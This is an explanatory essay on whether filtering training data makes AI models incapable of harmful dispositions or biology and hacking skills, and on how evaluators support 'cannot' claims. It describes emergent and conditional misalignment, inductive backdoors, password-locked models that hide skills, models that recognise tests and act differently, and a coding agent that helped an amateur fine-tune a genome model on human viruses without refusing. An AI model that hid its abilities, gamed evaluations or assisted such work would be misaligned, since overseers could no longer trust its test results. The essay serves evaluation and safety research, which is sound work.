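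Ignorance alone doesn't explain the lower rate, since a model that chose at random would score 50 percent. The unfiltered model's score is closer to 50 percent, and it also had the strongest tendency to favor whichever option came first. The researchers showed every scenario in both orders, so such a habit pushes the average toward 50. Suppose that a model picked the first option 60 percent of the time for this reason alone, and otherwise behaved like the filtered model. Its rate would be

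$$0.2\times 50\% + 0.8\times 30.9\% \approx 34.7\%,$$

which would account for about 4 of the 14 points. A bias of that size would leave most of the difference unexplained.

After post-training, the model trained on the most text about misbehaving AI was less misaligned than the filtered one. This fits the idea from the earlier experiment with 4chan text that a model can more easily learn to avoid a behavior if it has a clear concept of that behavior. But when Tice and colleagues added documents about misbehaving AI only near the end of pretraining, the misalignment rate after post-training was about 45 percent. They have no clear explanation for the difference, so these results don't establish that training on text about misbehavior makes models safer.

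Adding documents about well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering. Doing both lowered the rate to 4.2 percent before post-training, but after post-training, filtering the other text made little difference. Removing bad examples doesn't give a model the idea it needs of how an AI system should act.

The improvements also survived further harmless training. Tice and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python programs, and misalignment stayed roughly the same. If the misbehavior had been only weakly suppressed, we might have expected training on unrelated material to bring it back, so this result suggests that pretraining had changed what the models tend to do by default. However, the models only had to choose between written options, and they were too weak for the researchers to test whether they would carry out a deception.

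Filtering may still remove knowledge that a model needs to act on some dispositions. Tice and colleagues give the example of detailed discussions of how developers monitor a model's written reasoning, which could help the model infer when someone is watching. A model that had never read such discussions might be just as inclined to deceive but worse at it.

### Whether narrow training brings broad misbehavior back

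Fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of bad behavior can make it behave badly in general, which researchers call emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which models were trained to write insecure code. They then gave misaligned answers 20 percent of the time on eight selected questions unrelated to code, and 6 percent of the time on a set of 48 that the researchers had fixed in advance. The effect largely disappeared when the training presented the same code as material for a security course, so the code itself can't have been the cause. The models seem to have learned what sort of character would give insecure code to an unsuspecting user.

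This gives evaluators a version of the unrelated-text test that works for dispositions. They train a filtered model on examples of one bad behavior and look for misbehavior that the examples didn't contain. Tice and colleagues ran this test on their four models, using separate sets of bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports. Every model became broadly misaligned after training on each set, and no kind of pretraining text consistently reduced the effect. After training only on bad medical advice, the filtered model gave answers that included the claim that men should hold most of the decision-making power in society.

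Filtering had lowered the default rate but didn't reliably protect the model once somebody fine-tuned it on bad advice. That is good evidence that broad misbehavior was suppressed in the filtered model, since medical examples could hardly have taught it views about men and women. But the filter removed text about AI and left in everything about cruel and dishonest people. The result therefore shows that a model can become broadly misaligned after reading very little about misbehaving AI, but not what would happen if it had never read about malice, which would require filtering out most of history and literature.

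*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* offers a more direct test. It identifies a small set of directions in a model's activations that exist before any fine-tuning on bad examples and are common to four unrelated kinds of bad behavior. Keeping the activations free of those directions throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 percent to zero. Adding them to a model without that fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 percent of the time. Like a steering vector that works for many different requests, this suggests that the model already had most of what it needed to behave badly. The same directions would be well worth looking for in Tice and colleagues' filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart.

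*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues for a rival explanation, that narrow fine-tuning only removes the controls a developer added, so the model reverts toward the original text predictor. This is hard to reconcile with the results for the model trained on text about well-behaved AI. Before post-training, that model chose the misaligned action only 9 percent of the time, so undoing the post-training should have left it fairly well behaved. Instead, narrow fine-tuning made it much more misaligned.

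Fine-tuning can make a model misaligned even when the data looks harmless. In *Weird generalization and inductive backdoors*, researchers trained a model on individually harmless facts that together describe Hitler, such as a fondness for Wagner. The model took on a Hitler persona and became broadly misaligned. A filter that judges each example separately would probably not remove such data.

An evaluator can also miss emergent misalignment by testing only with ordinary prompts. According to *Conditional misalignment* (2026), common remedies can leave the misalignment in place but make it appear only when the context contains certain cues. Tests of a filtered model should therefore also include prompts that resemble its fine-tuning data.

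### When removing the responsible examples changes little

Models can acquire dispositions after pretraining as well as during it. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that most safety-relevant properties of its Gemini models seem to come from pretraining together with supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers), rather than from later reinforcement learning. The team doesn't extend this finding to other models, but it does raise the question of whether developers could remove a disposition by filtering the example answers.

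A 2026 experiment with OLMo-3, an open model with 7 billion weights, tested this on mostly harmless habits, such as telling upset users that their feelings are valid or presenting both sides of an argument. The researchers fine-tuned the model on about 25,000 examples and scored each example for how much it seemed to contribute to each habit. They used four kinds of scoring:

- an estimate, from the training mathematics, of each example's influence on the model's behavior
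- a probe trained to recognize the habit in the activations
- a comparison of how fine-tuning changed the activations on each example and on questions that bring out the habit
- ratings by another language model

They removed the 10 or 25 percent of examples with the highest scores and repeated the fine-tuning. For most habits, this worked no better than removing the same number of examples at random.

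The methods did work in a control experiment. The researchers mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless conversations, and the resulting model gave broadly misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Removing 6,000 examples at random lowered this to 13.9 percent. Removing those that the probe scored highest lowered it to 2.7 percent, and using the language model's ratings to choose which to remove lowered it to zero. *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution with Denoised Representation* (2025) also found that filtering worked when researchers had added a known set of unsafe examples to harmless data. Removing the 100 most suspicious examples made the retrained model safer.

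Filtering works in these cases because the behavior comes from a separate group of examples, but the assistant habits apparently didn't come from one. Most of them appeared even when the researchers fine-tuned OLMo-3 only on programming problems. Even before fine-tuning, the model often produced a habit when given the beginning of an answer, cut off just before the habit would appear. The researchers' best guess is that the model had already learned to imitate an assistant, and that almost any fine-tuning brought out this character with all its habits. The main exception was refusal, which fine-tuning did teach and filtering could reduce.

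Critics pointed out that this was an experiment on fine-tuning, and the researchers agreed that it isn't evidence about filtering pretraining text. OLMo-3 had also gone through an intermediate training stage on material much like the fine-tuning examples, so the habits may have come from that unfiltered text. When the researchers started from a version without that stage, the model needed four times as much fine-tuning to act as an assistant, but it showed mostly the same habits. Their most surprising result was that the model kept using bold formatting after they had removed all of it from the examples. That result is also in doubt, because when a reader tried to repeat it with different examples, the model used less bold text. The reader also found bold text in 69 percent of the original model's answers, while the researchers had reported 29 percent.

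### What to expect from removing harmful authors

The developer who deletes every post by a forum's most abusive users should get a model that is less abusive in ordinary use, because abuse makes up a smaller share of the conversations it learned to continue. The size of the reduction depends on what remains in the data. In the 4chan experiment, leaving out all 4chan data reduced toxicity but did not come close to eliminating it.

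Nothing in the experiments so far suggests that such a model would be incapable of abuse. It may even have read enough about the banned users to imitate them. If other members often mention one user's favorite band, hometown and feud with the moderators, those details might point to that user's character, as a love of Wagner helped point to Hitler's. Deleting the posts of everyone who ever mentioned the abusers would remove these details, but it would also remove much of the forum.

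To claim more than a lower default rate of abuse, the developer would have to compare the model with one trained the same way on unfiltered data. The developer should test both models with plain requests for insults and with prompts that include a few sample insults. The developer should also give both the same fine-tuning on another bad habit, such as careless medical advice, and then test them in ordinary conversations where nobody asks for abuse. If both become equally abusive, removing the authors from the training data changed little beyond the model's default behavior.

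That may still be worth doing for a company that runs the model on its own computers, because it cares a great deal about how often ordinary users encounter abuse. The benefit is much smaller once the weights are public.

### What would refute the hypothesis

So far, researchers have compared a filter for biology in one set of models with filters for harmful text or discussion of AI in others. The models differ in size and training, and biology exams measure something quite different from compliance. A fair test would train models of the same design in the same way, filtering a set of facts from one model's data and examples of a disposition, such as abusiveness, from another's. Both filters would remove about the same amount of text.

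O'Brien and colleagues' hypothesis predicts that a few examples, or training on some unrelated bad habit, would make the second model about as abusive as its unfiltered twin, while the first would remain ignorant of any fact that nobody supplied. Two results would count against it:

1. The second model stays polite under prompts, steering and narrow fine-tuning that make its twin abusive, and learns abuse only from large amounts of abusive text. It must also still understand ordinary descriptions of conflict, since otherwise the filter has merely made it worse at language.
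2. In a test like Deeb and Roger's, fine-tuning the first model on some of the removed facts brings back the others. Filtering would then have failed to keep out precise knowledge as well.

Models trained on old text offer a cheaper test. Levine and colleagues hope that such models will help explain where dispositions come from. The training text for their model, all from before 1931, contains almost nothing about AI but plenty about murderers, swindlers and tyrants. Suppose researchers fine-tuned this model and its modern twin on the same bad medical advice. If both became broadly misaligned, older writing about people would be enough to produce the effect. If the old-text model learned to give bad advice but behaved well otherwise, the broader misbehavior would seem to depend on something in modern text, which a filter might be able to remove.

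## When evaluators may say that a model cannot do something

Evaluators cannot try every prompt, dataset and training method on a model, so they have to stop at some point and report what they found. A behavior that hasn't appeared by then may still be possible. In a University of Oxford (2025) press release about the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, said that the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts." In the paper, O'Brien and colleagues claim only that their models resisted up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning. The models' scores rose during that attack, so they could acquire some of the knowledge when trained on papers that contained it.

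### The parts of a "cannot" claim

Let $\theta$ be the model's weights, $a$ an attempt to elicit the behavior, $s(\theta,a)$ the score that the attempt reaches, and $\tau$ the score that counts as having the behavior. To say that the model cannot do it is to say that

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}} s(\theta,a)<\tau,$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of attempts that the claim covers. If $\mathcal{A}$ includes training on unlimited data, the claim is false of every model, even one with random weights. An evaluator therefore has to state the limits of $\mathcal{A}$ along with the score.

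The result can depend on which test evaluators use. O'Brien and colleagues' strictly filtered model looked ignorant on completion questions but less so on multiple choice. Neither format tests whether the model could guide someone through a laboratory procedure.

What evaluators may say depends just as much on the access people have to the model. A chatbot's users can only send it prompts. Customers of a fine-tuning service can also train the model, though the company can reject their data. People who download the weights can do anything with them, so a test that used only prompts is poor evidence about what they could get the model to do.

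The budget includes skill and time as well as computing, and all three become easier to supply over time. *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, from the AI policy research organization GovAI, describes how a person with no expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fine-tune Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans. Evo 2 is the genome model whose developers had filtered certain viruses out of its training data. The work took one weekend, and Claude Code never refused. GovAI still thinks the risk from Evo 2 is probably low, because other public models already outperform it. But the case suggests that a claim about what a lone amateur can do with a filtered model may become outdated even if nobody changes the model.

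The claim also has to cover the data an attacker could get and the tools and documents the model may use. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models could hardly answer questions about papers in the target domain unless they had the abstracts. Many models can now search the web, so a claim that holds only without documents applies to less and less real use.

Evaluators try only some of the attempts in $\mathcal{A}$, so they also need an argument that the others would not have done much better.

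### How inability arguments work

Engineers who build dangerous machinery face a similar problem, and many of them write a safety case to address it. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes this as an organized argument, based on evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument shows otherwise. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), safety cases formally began in the British nuclear industry in 1965.

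The simplest kind for AI is the inability argument, which holds that a system couldn't cause a catastrophe even if nothing restricted it. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, break it into these steps:

1. A red team, whose job is to think like an attacker, lists the ways in which users or the system itself could cause the harm.
2. The red team designs safe substitute tasks, chosen so that a system that fails them couldn't carry out those plans.
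3. The system fails the tasks even after fine-tuning on them.
4. Fine-tuning reliably brings out abilities of this kind.
5. The system will remain incapable while it is in use, even as it learns or people modify it.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous strategies to stand in for real attackers.

A suppressed behavior could go undetected at step 4. Clymer and colleagues give several reasons why fine-tuning might miss an ability. The system may be able to do the task only in a different way from the examples, the training may fail for technical reasons, or the examples may be too few or too similar. A very advanced system might also resist the training on purpose. Experiments with password-locked models are the most direct evidence on step 4.

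*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) develops an inability argument for cyberattacks and discusses in more detail how hard evaluators should try to elicit a capability. The effort should depend on the attacker's skill. Modest elicitation may be enough for an unskilled attacker, but a skilled one calls for refined prompts, tools and fine-tuning. Evaluators should keep improving their methods until they see no more accidental failures and extra work brings little gain. Ideally, they should stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement.

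That rule is sensible, but scores can stop rising while a skill is still hidden, as they did when reinforcement learning failed on some password-locked models. A plateau is therefore much better evidence that a behavior is absent if the same methods have recovered it in a model where it was known to be suppressed. Goemans and colleagues also concede that some attackers, especially governments, may have better training data than any evaluator. They suggest setting the danger threshold low enough to allow for this.

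### Where filtering enters the argument

Clymer and colleagues mention data filtering only briefly, together with unlearning. They class it as a control measure, a restriction that the developer keeps in force while the system runs, rather than as part of an inability argument. The developer would keep testing whether the system could relearn the dangerous facts, and would erase them again if it had. They rate such an argument as weak to moderate at best, partly because many harmful plans, such as persuading people to help, don't depend on particular facts.

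A developer who publishes the weights can't keep testing every copy or erase anything from them. Filtering then has to support an inability argument, and it could do so at two of the steps. At step 4, good records of what the filter removed and how much it missed make it less likely that a failed attempt has overlooked a hidden ability. At step 5, the developer has to predict what people will later manage to do with the model. If the behavior is absent, the developer needs to predict only how easily people can get the missing content and train on it. If it is suppressed, the developer also has to account for any elicitation method someone might invent.

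One of Clymer and colleagues' recommendations doesn't transfer well to filtered models. They suggest showing a margin of safety by testing easier versions of the dangerous task, since a system that fails those is presumably far from being able to do the task itself. But a filtered model may fail the easiest questions in the target domain while keeping all its skill at reading and reasoning, so supplying one abstract per question can nearly eliminate a margin that looked wide. A filtered model's margin of safety depends on how much content someone would have to supply.

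Buhl and colleagues sketch how a safety case could allow for later changes. Their hypothetical developer leaves room for a year of improvements in prompting and supporting software, and for further training that uses over 10 percent of the computation spent on pretraining. Beyond those allowances, the developer has to write a new safety case. The numbers are only illustrative, but no filtering experiment so far comes close to meeting them. Ten percent of the pretraining in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment would be 55 billion tokens, about 180 times as many as in their longest attack. The filtered protein models caught up with their unfiltered twins after further training equal to less than half a percent of pretraining.

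A new safety case is also of limited use once a model's weights are public. Goemans and colleagues point out that nobody can effectively take such a model offline, so developers need to anticipate more in the original safety case.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI made the most ambitious attempt by a developer to find the upper limit of a filtered model's abilities, using gpt-oss, which it released with public weights in August 2025. It had filtered the model's pretraining text for hazardous biological knowledge, reusing filters from GPT-4o, and had cut several biology datasets roughly in half. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but couldn't train such a model from scratch.

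The researchers used reinforcement learning to attack the larger version of the model. They first rewarded it for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. Then, to maximize its skill in biology, they trained it to use a web browser and gave it public exam questions, material developed with specialists, and laboratory protocols containing errors that another model had inserted for it to find.

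The released model scored zero on long written questions about the stages of creating a biological threat because it refused to answer them. The fine-tuned version scored above the human expert baseline of about 20 percent. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to the browser and the end of refusals, so part of the apparent inability was suppression. However, the fine-tuned model remained worse than the experts at finding errors in protocols, even after training aimed at that weakness.

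OpenAI compared the fine-tuned gpt-oss with a version of o3 that didn't refuse. gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's own biology tests and lower on the rest. On four tests from SecureBio, a nonprofit, the two models were about level on average. OpenAI had already judged that o3 did not reach its "High" threshold, which in biology means giving beginners meaningful help in creating known threats. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the threshold either.

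Wallace and colleagues also trained the model on 264 hacking puzzles. This barely helped, so they tried other methods, including training on another model's successful solutions and letting gpt-oss choose among several possible next moves. None added more than four percentage points. Goemans and colleagues would let evaluators stop at this kind of plateau. The extra training plausibly added little because the model mostly failed by wasting time, misusing its tools or giving up too soon, and its general training had already targeted those faults.

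The study is less informative about the filter. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, which does about equally well on general tests and whose developers had not halved the biology data. After both had the same training against refusals, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as its general ability would predict. The researchers conclude that filtering brought no easy gains in safety, and that attackers might not quickly gain much by training gpt-oss on more biology. But o4-mini isn't an unfiltered copy of gpt-oss, and the comparison mainly tests the effect of halving some datasets, so it can't show what the filter for hazardous text achieved.

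They did not try putting the filtered documents back, which they acknowledge might have made the model more dangerous. If the filter had worked, this would have been the most important attack to try. The table compares their biology test with the longest attack by O'Brien and colleagues.

| | O'Brien and colleagues | Wallace and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Full weights | Full weights |
| Measure | One public biology exam | Eight biology tests |
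| Computing | 10,000 steps, about $50 | Attacker with millions of dollars |
| Data | 305 million tokens on the removed subject | Biology tasks, without the filtered documents |
| Tools | None | Web browser |
| Result | Still below the unfiltered twin | Mostly level with o3 or below it |

A realistic attacker on a filtered model would train it on the missing papers and then let it look things up. O'Brien and colleagues tried a low-effort version of this with an open-book test after fine-tuning, which defeated all their safeguards.

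### What developers published in 2026

*Technical Safeguards Against Extreme Misuse of AI*, an August 2026 survey from GovAI, lists filtering pretraining data as one of five current safeguards. Developers also mention filtering, but they rarely use it to support a claim that a model cannot do something. Meta says that Muse Spark's protections start with filtering its training data. Yet Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* gives the model a score of 88.4 percent on WMDP-Bio, a weapons-related biology exam, compared with 88.7 for GPT-5.4 and 90.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Despite the filtering, Muse Spark could answer these questions about as well as its competitors. Meta concluded that the model was likely to be "high risk" in chemistry and biology without further safeguards, and relied on refusals and monitoring to justify releasing it.

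The filter may have had an effect despite those scores, since an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data might have scored higher, or done better at tasks that a multiple-choice exam doesn't cover. Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), which covers the model's next version, describes the aim as realistic estimates under "maximum elicitation." Where refusals might interfere, Meta also tested a variant that had never had refusal training. This removes the most common cause of suppression, but it wouldn't reveal an ability that only fine-tuning brings out. Meta reasonably keeps some details of its safeguards secret to avoid weakening them, so outsiders have to take part of the argument on trust.

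Anthropic describes the training of Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as using "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification." That could describe a filter that removes weapons research or one that removes only spam. To check a claim that a capability is absent, an outsider would need to know what the filter targeted and how much it missed, how an unfiltered twin scored (even a comparison between smaller models would help), and which elicitation methods the evaluators tried and with how much effort. O'Brien and colleagues published a twin comparison, an attack, and the weights, but for models much weaker than commercial ones. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic published a twin comparison without an attack, and Wallace and colleagues published an attack without a twin comparison.

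Rules and standards for reporting are developing. In 2025, GovAI researchers and others proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations. OpenAI (2026) published a framework explaining how its practices fit California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. The UK AI Security Institute concluded that filtering works for biological models but may not survive fine-tuning, which is a good example of a government body stating a limit along with a result.

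Evaluators also need a way to report that they don't know. On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out critical hacking abilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Less than four weeks later, after more evaluations, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model met the critical threshold. These announcements don't concern filtered data, but "we cannot rule it out" is often the right verdict on a filtered model too. That verdict should trigger the same precautions as "it can" until someone has done better tests.

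Evidence from default behavior is weaker when a model recognizes tests, because the model may behave differently when it thinks nobody is testing it. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests more often than any model it had examined before. Meta found signs that this changed the model's behavior in 3 of 20 evaluations, but none of those 3 were about dangerous capabilities. Meta concedes that behavioral tests can't rule out that a model is clever enough to make its results look credible.

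### A decision with invented numbers

Suppose that a developer has filtered out everything about a family of pesticides first made in 2015 and wants to publish the model's weights. (All the figures in this example are invented.) The evaluators write four-option questions about facts that don't help anyone guess one another. They use some of the questions for fine-tuning, keep 400 for the test, and examine four models:

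- the filtered model
- its unfiltered twin
- a copy of the twin that hides the skill, because the evaluators have fine-tuned it to guess unless the prompt contains a password
- a model of the same design trained only on text from before 2015, which never could have learned the subject

Before fine-tuning, every model except the twin scores close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. The evaluators then train all four models on the same questions and test them on the other 400. The table shows three possible outcomes.

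| Model | Before training | Supports "absent" | Supports "suppressed" | Decides nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 27% | 31% | 62% | 29% |
| Unfiltered twin | 70% | 73% | 73% | 71% |
| Hides the skill | 26% | 69% | 69% | 30% |
| Never could | 25% | 30% | 30% | 28% |

In the "absent" column, training brought out the skill in the model that hides it, so the method can find at least that kind of hidden knowledge. The filtered model gained no more than the model that could never have known the answers, whose 5-point gain must come from practice or luck. With 400 questions, the one-point difference between those two models has a margin of error of about 6 points. The filtered model could therefore still have up to 7 points of real knowledge, about a sixth of the twin's 43-point advantage over the model that could never have known the answers. "Absent" here means that any remaining knowledge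 is probably smaller than that.

In the "suppressed" column, the filtered model scores 62 percent on questions whose answers it never saw in fine-tuning. The model that never had the ability scores 30 percent and the twin scores 73 percent. The filtered model has therefore closed $(62-30)/(73-30)$, or about three-quarters, of the gap between them, so the filter evidently missed a lot of the data it was meant to remove.

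In the last column, the filtered model again scores near chance, but this doesn't show that the behavior is absent. Training also failed to bring out the skill in the model that hides it, so it would probably have failed on a filtered model with hidden knowledge too. The evaluators need a better method. They would learn equally little from training on the tested facts themselves if all four models then scored 70 percent, because that training could have taught the subject to any of them.

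How sure the evaluators need to be depends on what mistakes cost. If they call a hidden behavior absent, the developer publishes the weights, somebody finds a way to bring the behavior out, and nobody can recall the model. Suppose that this costs $200 million on average. The opposite mistake is to call a taught behavior hidden. A team that hadn't tested the model that never could might make it in the "absent" column, by taking the filtered model's rise from 27 to 31 percent for leftover knowledge. The developer would then withhold a useful model and perhaps abandon a filter that works, at a cost of, say, $10 million. If $p$ is the remaining probability that the behavior is suppressed, publishing has the lower expected cost when

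$$200p<10(1-p),\qquad\text{or}\qquad p<\frac{10}{210}\approx 4.8\%.$$

Suppose the evaluators get the "absent" result. They have also tried their method on ten models that hide skills in different ways, and it unlocked nine. A suppressed behavior would then give this result about 10 percent of the time, and an absent one perhaps 95 percent. If the evaluators began with even odds,

$$p=\frac{0.10}{0.10+0.95}\approx 9.5\%,$$

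which is still too high. Publishing would have an expected cost of $19 million, compared with $9 million for withholding the model.

The evaluators then try a second, equally reliable method, which also finds nothing. If the two methods fail for unrelated reasons, $p$ falls to 1.1 percent and the expected cost of publishing falls to about $2.2 million. They may now stop unless they can think of another test that costs less than $2.2 million, the most it could save. If both methods tend to miss the same hidden skills, the second result adds almost no evidence and they have to keep searching.

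A developer who keeps the weights private can withdraw the model if something goes wrong. If this option cuts the cost of missing a hidden behavior to $20 million, the developer can accept any $p$ below 33 percent, and one method would have been enough.

This calculation assumes that an absent behavior will stay too expensive for attackers to teach. If they could teach it from public data for $80, roughly the highest cost of restoring the viral proteins, publishing could lead to the same $200 million loss even if the evaluators were right that the behavior was absent.
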